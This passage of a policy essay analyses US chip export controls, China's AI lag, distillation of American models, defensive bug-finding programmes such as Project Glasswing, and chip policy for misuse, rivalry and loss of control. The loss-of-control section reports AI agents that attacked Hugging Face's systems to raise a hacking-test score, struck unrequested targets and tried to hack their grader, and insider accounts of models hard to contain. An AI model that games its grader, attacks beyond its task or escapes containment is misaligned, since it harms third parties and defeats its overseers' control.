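DeepSeek's own test results put V4 only about two months behind. This differs from CAISI's estimate mostly because the two chose different tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 solved 97 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 92 percent. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. CAISI's estimate is better because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, and because CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results.

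Later Chinese models have come closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December overall and an Anthropic model from February in cyber tasks, which are lags of six and four months. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 separately and put it four to seven months behind in cyber tasks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026, though that comparison isn't strictly between China and the United States.

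A rival's lag can differ greatly from one skill to another, so a single number can't describe it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model beat the leading American models in a test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. The evaluators asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best models.

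K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network. For a government trying to keep a specific capability out of reach, that one success matters more than how far K3 trails the best American model.

A percentage gap in test scores is a poor measure of how far behind in time a country's models are, because scores bunch together when most models can solve most of a test. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's annual AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the competition mathematics but 34 points behind on the private programming test.

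### Why the lag is not the effect of the controls

A country can lag because it started late, has less money, or knows less about the leader's methods. Epoch AI's comparison also starts in 2023, after the first US controls on AI chips took effect, so it has no earlier period to compare against.

How much the controls delay China depends on how many chips it would have bought without them. Suppose the United States has ten times China's compute, and each year American compute grows 2.5-fold and methods improve tenfold. The lag formula then gives 8.6 months, close to what CAISI measured for V4, although the match may be a coincidence. If China would have had a third of America's compute without controls, the lag would have been 4.1 months, and the controls would account for the other 4.5 months. If China would have had a fifth, the controls would account for 2.6 months. If American companies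 would have outspent Chinese ones ten to one anyway, the controls would account for none of the lag.

Chips that Chinese companies bought before the rules took effect complicate the estimate too. The lag might be small in 2025 because companies were still using chips from 2022, and the controls might have their full effect only as those chips fall further behind newer ones. A small lag therefore doesn't show that the controls can't work, or that they caused all of it.

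Release policies also introduce error into the estimated lag. CAISI's trend for DeepSeek V4 used publicly released models, but American companies sometimes keep their strongest models private, so the true lag behind the strongest American model is longer. Chinese companies tend to release theirs faster. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

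UK AISI measured a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025, even though America's share of the world's new compute was growing. The controls might still have been working, because copying from the leader and faster progress in methods both shorten the lag at any given ratio of compute. But the narrower gap counts against the expectation that a growing lead in chips will produce a growing lead in models.

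### DeepSeek

People on both sides of the argument about export controls cite DeepSeek. R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, caused a shock when it came out in January 2025, because it was close to the best American models even though China was under chip controls. Critics took this as proof that the controls had failed.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips suggests that the shortage was real, although a founder might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weaker product or attract state support.

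In August 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1 and OpenAI released GPT-5. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, OpenAI used about 18 times as much compute to train its model as DeepSeek did. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, and V3.1 scored 138.5. These figures suggest that although DeepSeek had become very good at using few chips, it had not made up for the shortage.

V4 Pro was still about eight months behind in April 2026, but it cost less to use than the closest American equivalent on five of CAISI's seven comparisons. A low price doesn't prove that a developer has plenty of chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the Select Committee on China, found that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised compute.

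Publishing the weights also lets a developer short of chips reach customers it could not serve itself. CAISI's evaluators ran V4 on Nvidia H200s and B200s rented in the cloud. Any foreign company can do the same, and China's chip shortage doesn't limit how many copies run abroad.

Huawei's chips are now easing the shortage inside China too. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). Running a finished model is easier than training one, because a failure interrupts only the requests that one copy was handling, while a failure in a large training run can stop thousands of chips at once. But DeepSeek can train models on any Nvidia chips it no longer needs for answering users.

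### Copying the leader's answers

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, shortens the lag regardless of chip supply. Solving a hard problem can take a great deal of computation, but a developer can buy the solution from an American model once and use it in training many times.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a model from Alibaba. Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that such methods had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

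Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named those companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It says the companies evaded restrictions by sending requests through middlemen who hid the user's location, sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switching automatically to another route when an American company blocked one.

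The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and conclude that it significantly shortens their development times. The size of the effect is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and none of them has published an experiment that separates the effect of distillation from that of the other factors.

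Even a modest effect from distillation could matter as much as the chip controls. In the example at threefold progress, suppose distillation halves the compute the actor needs. Under the control, the actor then reaches the capability after 14.6 months instead of 20.9, which almost cancels the seven-month delay. An actor with free access to chips could use distillation too and would reach the capability after 9.6 months, so the control still causes a delay, but of five months instead of seven.

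Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, and it works only after the leader has built the stronger model and let outsiders use it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied on it too heavily would depend on other people's breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

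Distillation may also copy some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's weak results in hacking, possibly because American models often refuse such requests, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. If so, at least one Chinese company closed the gap quickly. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

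Refusing to export chips does nothing to stop distillation, so a government that wants to slow it has to get the companies that sell access to their models to check who their customers are and look for suspicious patterns of use.

### Do the controls build China's chip industry?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued publicly that refusing to sell Nvidia's chips to China sends Chinese developers' money and engineering effort to Huawei. On this view, the United States gains some delay now but will have less control later, once China no longer needs American chips. Nvidia also wants to sell the chips.

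DeepSeek's work on Huawei's Ascend 950 is good evidence that withholding Nvidia chips can encourage work on alternatives. The company has published code that runs a popular model on Huawei's chips, so others can copy the work instead of repeating it. DeepSeek might have put much less effort into this if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. This is strong evidence that free sales would not have persuaded Beijing to stay dependent on foreign chips. It is weaker evidence that China would have built its own industry just as soon without the controls, because a government can want self-sufficiency for decades while its companies keep buying better foreign products, and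 the controls gave those companies a reason to switch.

Chinese chip output would have to grow very fast to reverse the delay, though. Suppose American chips would supply 70 percent of China's new compute under free trade, as in the earlier example of H200 sales, and total supply would grow 2.5-fold a year. If the controls made Chinese output grow threefold a year, that output would take 6.6 years to match the yearly supply under free trade. At fourfold growth it would take 2.6 years, and at 2.5-fold or less it would never catch up. Even with faster growth, China would need more time to make up for the chips it had missed in the meantime.

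Growth of that kind looks unlikely this decade. More customers can't help Huawei much while it is short of high-bandwidth memory, and controls on chipmaking equipment directly limit production of that memory. The argument is therefore stronger against withholding chips while selling China the machines to make them than against withholding both.

If a capability might arrive in the next two or three years, the delay from withholding chips probably outweighs the loss of later control. The loss of control could matter more for a capability ten or fifteen years away, but nobody can forecast Chinese chipmaking well enough to be sure.

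### When a few months matter

A short delay helps most when someone has a specific use for the time. If the owners of a vulnerable program need two months to fix it, a 2.4-month delay can prevent an attack altogether, while a one-month delay may prevent nothing.

Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions were breached within days of each other in September and October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If chip controls had delayed that model by three months, the attacker might have struck in the new year instead. The delay would have protected the banks only if, during those months, they had fixed the relevant weaknesses or the police had caught the attacker.

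Delaying a Chinese developer can also delay people whom the US government could never stop from buying a few chips. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so a criminal who relies on these models has to wait for the companies to finish training them. The wait ends early if anyone else publishes a comparable model.

In a close contest between states, a few months could decide which side first automates its AI research or finds the flaws in the other's military networks. But a model that helps people make biological weapons would remain dangerous for decades. Delaying it by seven months prevents only the attacks that would have happened in those months, unless governments use the time to stockpile vaccines or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders.

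## Using a lead in computing power to defend against capabilities that have spread

A government that can't stop a capability from spreading may still be able to make it less harmful before it arrives. A lead in chips may therefore be useful even to an official whose main worry is a fixed capability. The argument has four premises. The first two are that dangerous capabilities appear first in the leaders' models, which have the most compute behind them, and that other people get them later. The third is that the leaders can use the time between to build defences, with stronger models or more copies of them. The fourth is that those defences reach the people at risk before the attackers do.

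Pilz and colleagues make this case with hacking as their main example. By the time a criminal can run a model that finds flaws in software, the leaders have a better one and can look for the same flaws first. They say this works only if the technology does not strongly favour attack, the leaders' models are clearly better than the attacker's, and the law lets defenders act. The gap between the models is widest when the attacker is an individual and much narrower when it is a state.

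In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave the name *adaptation buffer* to the time for preparation between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. The essay responds to people who want to prevent dangerous models from spreading indefinitely into the future. Toner asks them to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that real nuclear controls have been costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb still needs enriched uranium.

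Toner would therefore delay the spread of a capability a little and use the time to prepare. Preparation can begin before a model has the capability, once developers can clearly see it coming. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer by starting it earlier, while chip controls can lengthen it only by delaying the capability's spread.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define the goal of such preparation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. If a thousand criminals have a hacking model and each breaks into ten hospitals a year, adaptation means reducing the number of hospitals each criminal breaks into. Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation becomes more important as the number of developers grows, because it gets harder to control who builds what.

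### How much time defenders need

A defence works only if the buffer is longer than the time it takes to find the weakness, make the fix and install it.

For software, installation is usually the longest step. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the average time to write a fix for a serious flaw at two weeks. Users then take much longer to install it, and the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). If finding the flaw takes a month, then finding it, writing the fix and installing it take more than four months in total, and half of the users will still be unprotected at that point.

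Some companies will be unprotected for much longer. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports on 1,293 companies where between 86 and 97 percent of the serious flaws still open had been open for at least three months. Counting only open flaws exaggerates the usual delay, because it leaves out those that companies fixed quickly. But the figures show that many companies have a backlog they would not clear during a buffer of a few months.

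### Giving defenders the stronger model first

Anthropic began testing the argument in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. The programme gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release, so that they could search their own software for flaws. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

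Within about a month, about 50 partners using the stronger model had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as high or critical severity. Several reported finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better at this than other models and complains that Anthropic releases too little detail for anyone to check. The complaint about detail is fair, but some outside evidence contradicts his view of the model's strength. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

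Fixing the flaws has been slow in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects. By late May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible security flaws by October, but people had checked only about 6,000 of them. The company sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had agreed to take them in bulk, which left the maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, checked 34 of the reports he had received. He found that 19 did not describe security flaws and confirmed six as minor flaws.

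The backlog then grew. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), findings in Anthropic's public ledger rose from 26,153 to 37,966 between early September and early November, while fixes rose from 202 to 217. The ledger misses some fixes. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 in September, about twice the ledger's count. But by November Anthropic had reported about 5,100 distinct findings to maintainers, so even doubling the ledger's count would leave more than 90 percent of them unfixed.

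More chips would not have helped much here, because there were too few people to check reports and write fixes. Companies working on their own code did far better because they didn't have to persuade a volunteer that a flaw was real before changing the code. Customers of Claude Security, a product that used a weaker public model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write fixes, and models may eventually do more of the checking too.

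Most of the unfixed flaws may never matter. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small share of known flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had used only two. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. However, past attacks took a skilled person's time to build, so attackers chose flaws that were worth the effort. If a cheap model can build an attack, attackers may exploit many more flaws.

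Anthropic expected the buffer to be short. When it added about 150 organisations in June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. But by September, the Z.ai model that the House Homeland Security Committee described had already caught up with Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, so the buffer for that one skill seems to have lasted about five months.

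### A fix that people could not install in time

In October 2026, the weak point was getting fixes installed. Researchers had used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. The flaws, soon called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

Word of the flaw got out before the PHP developers released the fix on October 21, so the buffer had ended before website owners had anything to install. Amazon had detected an attempted attack on October 17, according to a collection of reports in Tsai (2026), *PHP2Shell*. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security company OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers, records a suspicious request about 16 hours before the release.

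Other precautions were of limited use. Gina Peter Banyard, one of PHP's main developers, wrote that the only remedy was to update. Government agencies across Europe took websites offline while they updated, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell*.

Many systems had no official update. The flaws go back to PHP 5.4, but Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for version 8.1 or anything older. OffSeq notes that source-code fixes exist for three of the older versions, but an administrator would have to find and apply them. PHP also runs inside devices that few people think of as computers. Sanabria, a security practitioner, gives the example of a twelve-year-old home router, although such a device is at low risk if strangers can't reach it over the internet. Lengthening the buffer doesn't protect systems whose owners never install the fix.

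The damage was small, at least at first. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that exploitation attempts became widespread soon after the release, but *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) found no successful large-scale attacks by late October. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted.

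Sanabria's explanation is that the flaws were very hard to exploit. The published attack programs did not work, and two security companies that apparently had working ones kept them private. Website owners therefore had extra time because attackers lacked skill. A model that is good at building exploits would remove that extra time, so the mild outcome in October is poor evidence of how much harm the next such flaw would do.

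### When better models help the attacker more

Better AI models help both attackers and defenders find flaws, and the balance between the two sides can change as both improve. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, examines how extra investment by both sides affects a conflict. Pilz and colleagues draw on it to argue that the effect varies greatly between technologies, and that missiles, for example, are likely to favour the attacker. For software flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that extra investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

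A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find a share *a* of them and defenders independently find a share *d*. Users install the fixes for a share *s* of what the defenders find before the attackers strike. The number of flaws the attackers can use is then

*U* = 100*a*(1 − *sd*).

Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, both sides have equally good models, and users install every fix in time. Attackers have 9 usable flaws when each side finds 10, 25 when each finds 50, and 9 again when each finds 90. The number falls after the halfway point because defenders have usually found the same flaws as the attackers.

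If users install only half the fixes in time, that turning point never comes, and every improvement in the models makes users less safe. The attackers have 37.5 usable flaws when each side finds half of the flaws, and 50 when each side finds all of them.

A lead lets the defenders find more flaws than the attackers. In the table, the attackers' model finds half the flaws, and the defenders' model finds either half or 90 percent.

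| Share of fixes installed in time | Usable flaws if defenders find 50% | Usable flaws if defenders find 90% | Reduction due to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 5 | 80% |
| 50% | 37.5 | 27.5 | 27% |
| 10% | 47.5 | 45.5 | 4% |

The better model helps users who update promptly a great deal, but does almost nothing for those who don't. Firefox, which normally updates itself, is near the top of the table, and an old router is at the bottom.

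The formula overstates how many usable flaws attackers would have left, because it assumes that the two sides search independently. Everyone tends to find the easy flaws first, so a strong model may find nearly everything a weaker one would. The Glasswing ledger gives some support for this, with more than 1,600 findings marked as duplicates. If the overlap were complete, attackers would have no usable flaws left when users installed every fix, but 25 when users installed only half.

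### Why biology is harder

A stronger model may not be able to counter a threat that a weaker model helped create. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker model.

Defending against a toxin or a virus is harder than designing one. The designer needs one that does enough damage, while the defender has to identify it, find a drug or vaccine that stops it, and make sure the treatment doesn't harm patients. Factories then have to produce the treatment and doctors have to give it to people one at a time, whereas a software company can send a fix to a billion devices overnight.

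Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after trials on about 30,000 people. Most of those eleven months went on testing and manufacturing. A better AI model might have saved a few days of design work and could perhaps have helped to plan the trials. If an attacker released several agents at once, defenders would have to repeat much of the testing and manufacturing for each.

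The more promising defences work without anyone knowing in advance which pathogen is coming. Toner, who is not a biosecurity expert and offers these only as examples, lists the following:

- screening orders for synthetic DNA and other key materials
- broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine
- factories that can quickly scale up production of a new vaccine or treatment
- stockpiles of masks and other protective equipment
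- wider monitoring for outbreaks.

Pilz and colleagues add controls on laboratory equipment. A mask filters out an engineered virus as effectively as a natural one, no matter how good the AI model that helped design it.

None of these defences depends much on having more chips than a rival. Governments need money, factories, laws and a way to make every DNA supplier comply, since an attacker will look for the one that doesn't screen. Frontier models mostly provide warning, because developers can test whether a new model helps novices with biological work before anyone else has a model as strong. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun. If so, governments have now had more than a year of it.

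### Who builds the defences, and for whom

A country can have a large lead in computing power and use none of it for defence. Companies use their chips for profitable work, and protecting a small water utility earns little. Pilz and colleagues expect that governments may have to hire the leading developers to build defences. Some defences would also need new legal powers. A system that stops attacks automatically might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval. Protecting people from AI-written manipulation might mean reading their private messages, which many would consider worse than the manipulation.

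The owner of the model also decides whom to protect. After its June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 organisations, the new ones from more than 15 countries, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing and a related programme into three levels of access in October. New partners must first meet security requirements, which makes sense for a dangerous model but may exclude the hospitals and small governments that most need help.

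People outside the programme still benefit when someone fixes software they use. A ministry in a poor country can get a corrected open-source library for free, as long as it has staff to install it and systems new enough to run it. American allies with good security teams should therefore do reasonably well even without access to the model. Poorer countries, which keep old equipment in use for longer, could face attackers' new tools at the same time as everyone else but get the defences years later.

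Theft can end the buffer early. Pilz and colleagues expect states, competitors and major terrorist groups to try to steal the leaders' models. Someone who steals a Glasswing partner's password can use the model only until Anthropic notices and cancels the account, but a thief who takes the weights keeps the leader's best model permanently, and a lead in chips, however large, no longer ensures that the defenders have a better one. Toner also warns that a new technique might suddenly make publicly available models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, with no new training run to give warning.

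Near a performance ceiling, the leader's model stops being much better than the attacker's. The leader could still run many more copies, which is useful for watching a million computers at once. The extra copies are much less useful if the defenders are waiting for a volunteer to read a bug report or for a vaccine trial to finish.

### What a few more months are worth

Chip controls can lengthen the buffer even against people who have few or no AI chips, because many of them depend on open-weight models from China. In the earlier example with tenfold yearly progress in methods, controls delayed a follower by 2.4 months, or about 73 days. How much this delay helps depends on how quickly users act.

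Suppose the buffer is 150 days with the controls, roughly as long as in the comparison with Mythos Preview. Defenders take 30 days to find a flaw and 14 to write the fix, which leaves 106 days to install it. If half of the users still without the fix install it every 87 days, 57 percent are protected when the attackers arrive. Without the controls, users would have only 33 days, and 23 percent would be protected. Protecting 57 percent in that time would require half of the remaining users to install the fix every 27 days.

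On these figures, the controls protect about 44 percent of the users who would otherwise be exposed, a large benefit from a short delay. But the figures generously assume that defenders find the flaw in the first month and that a maintainer writes the fix immediately. Most of Glasswing's findings in open-source software have waited much longer for a fix. If no fix exists when the buffer ends, the extra 73 days protect nobody. Users could also get the same benefit without controls by updating faster, which would help against attackers who don't depend on Chinese models too.

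A lead used this way can do some lasting good, because once people have installed a fix, it keeps working even after the rival catches up. In biology, a few more months might be enough to stockpile masks or pass a law on DNA screening, but would not be enough to develop a universal flu vaccine, which researchers have been working on for decades.

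## Which goal suits misuse, great-power rivalry and loss of control

Misuse, great-power rivalry and loss of control each require a different chip policy. Misuse means that terrorists or another small group use a model to do harm, for example by hacking hospitals or making a biological weapon. Great-power rivalry means that a hostile state, such as China, gains a military or economic advantage from AI. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop it. For each threat, officials have to decide whom to deny, what to deny them, and for how long.

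### Misuse by small groups

Thousands of criminals and extremists might want a dangerous model, but almost none of them could train one. They need a finished model and about thirteen H100s to run it, and they can rent the chips if they can't buy them. A chip rule strict enough to stop them would also cover universities and small companies, and it would have to last as long as the attack remained possible. For a biological weapon, that means until DNA screening, vaccines and protective equipment have made the model's help much less useful.

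Chip limits can therefore reduce misuse only indirectly, by changing who trains dangerous models and who releases them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that whether people can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. That is true while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but once the weights are public, a user can remove the safeguards with further training.

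One careless release is enough to put a dangerous capability within reach of people who would misuse it. Suppose ten developers can train a model that helps with hacking, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that at least one publishes is 65 percent. If chip controls keep five of them from training the model that year, the chance falls to 41 percent. If the controls stop every developer but one, it is still 10 percent.

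Chip controls might also encourage releases, by making it harder for Chinese companies to serve foreign customers themselves. Nobody has measured this effect, and Chinese developers have other reasons to publish, but it could cancel some of the benefit of having fewer developers.

A government can also restrict releases directly, though this hurts legitimate users. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

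According to The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control*, early discussion of controlling compute, in 2021 and 2022, was about misuse of advanced AI in general. It then narrowed to China as a state that might misuse AI or reach human-level AI first. The essay calls this change misguided. The narrower focus also did little to address misuse by small groups.

### Rivalry between great powers

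The frontier-relative goal suits contests between states, such as attacks on each other's networks, because the side with the better AI has the advantage. The controls have to deny chips to the Chinese state and the companies it could call on for as long as the rivalry lasts.

A lead in AI means little unless it's clear what the lead is in. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and government offices. A drone force needs minerals, factories and trained soldiers as well as AI. Bauschard would count a gap only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting it launch cyberattacks that the victim can't detect or recover from.

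Some uses of AI become dangerous once a model reaches a fixed level of capability, however good a rival's model is. A government that watches its own citizens needs a model good enough to recognise faces and read messages. Its citizens have no opposing AI, so a better American model doesn't protect them. Designing a weapon can be similar, since a design that works is dangerous even if the other side has a better one.

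Mass surveillance needs many chips, but export controls are too late to prevent it in China. Suppose it takes 200,000 H100s. China had roughly ten times that many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if the median estimate for smuggling is right. If the computing power needed for each message falls 3.2-fold a year, the same system would need about 62,500 H100s a year later. The controls might still make the government choose between surveillance and other uses of its chips.

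National totals can also mislead when the contest is to train the best model. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It argued that China needed only to gather enough chips in one place for one company to keep up with the leading American one, and that China could probably already build a cluster of 100,000. But the number needed rises as frontier models advance. If a frontier model takes millions of chips by 2030, as CSIS expects on current trends, a mixture of smuggled, downgraded and Chinese-made chips will no longer be enough. Controls on the flow of new chips therefore suit this part of the rivalry better over time, as long as the leader's clusters keep growing.

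### Loss of control

An AI system that escapes human control is as dangerous in California as in Beijing, and the first one will probably appear where developers have the most compute. Preventing loss of control therefore requires restraining the leader as well as its rivals.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a test of hacking skill, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) adds that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers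 across the whole internet.

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, and others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are unnamed, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputes the account in the replies Mills quotes.

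Employees are also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would help with misuse, because criminals wouldn't have access to them. It would do much less to prevent loss of control. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and a company that keeps a model to itself will probably use it for AI research, where it can do the most to speed up the development of its successors. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

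To prevent loss of control, developers have to avoid building models more capable than they know how to control. That limit can rise as safety research improves. Refusing to sell chips to China does not make the leading American models less dangerous, but it does reduce the number of other developers who could lose control of a model in the next year or two. That reduction is valuable if the followers are less careful than the leaders.

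### Can a leader afford to slow down?

Amodei thinks a government can both stay ahead and be careful. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China were equally advanced, it would be rational for both to keep going, and nothing would stop them. But a country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still be in front. Bauschard reports that, in Amodei's September 2026 essay, AI companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. If they slow down more than that, Amodei expects China either to run the risks American companies were avoiding, or to avoid them and dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

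This is an argument for chip controls as a safety measure. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

The length of the lead sets the length of the pause only if the rival carries on at the same speed. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *f* of its former speed, while the rival moves at *s* times that speed. The rival draws level after *L* / (*s* − *f*) months. By then the leader has delayed its own progress by

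*D* = *L*(1 − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) months.

If *s* is 1, the delay is *L* whatever the leader does. With an eight-month lead, the leader can stop for eight months or go at half speed for sixteen. The table shows what happens if the rival reacts.

| Rival's speed after the leader slows | Delay if the leader stops | Delay if the leader goes at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's former speed | 16 months | No limit |
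| The leader's former speed | 8 months | 8 months |
| One and a half times that speed | 5.3 months | 4 months |

A rival might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and now has nothing new to copy, or it might speed up because its government sees a chance to win. Chip controls help by limiting how much it can speed up.

CAISI estimated the American lead over DeepSeek V4 at eight months, though it is probably longer if unreleased models count. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If methods improve tenfold a year and the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold, the lag formula used earlier implies that a one-year lead requires 25 times the rival's compute and a two-year lead 625 times. If methods improve threefold a year, the figures are 7.5 and 56 times. Published estimates put the American compute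 advantage between 7 and 12 times. Keeping methods secret would lengthen the lead without more chips, but the two-year lead in Amodei's 2025 example looks well out of reach.

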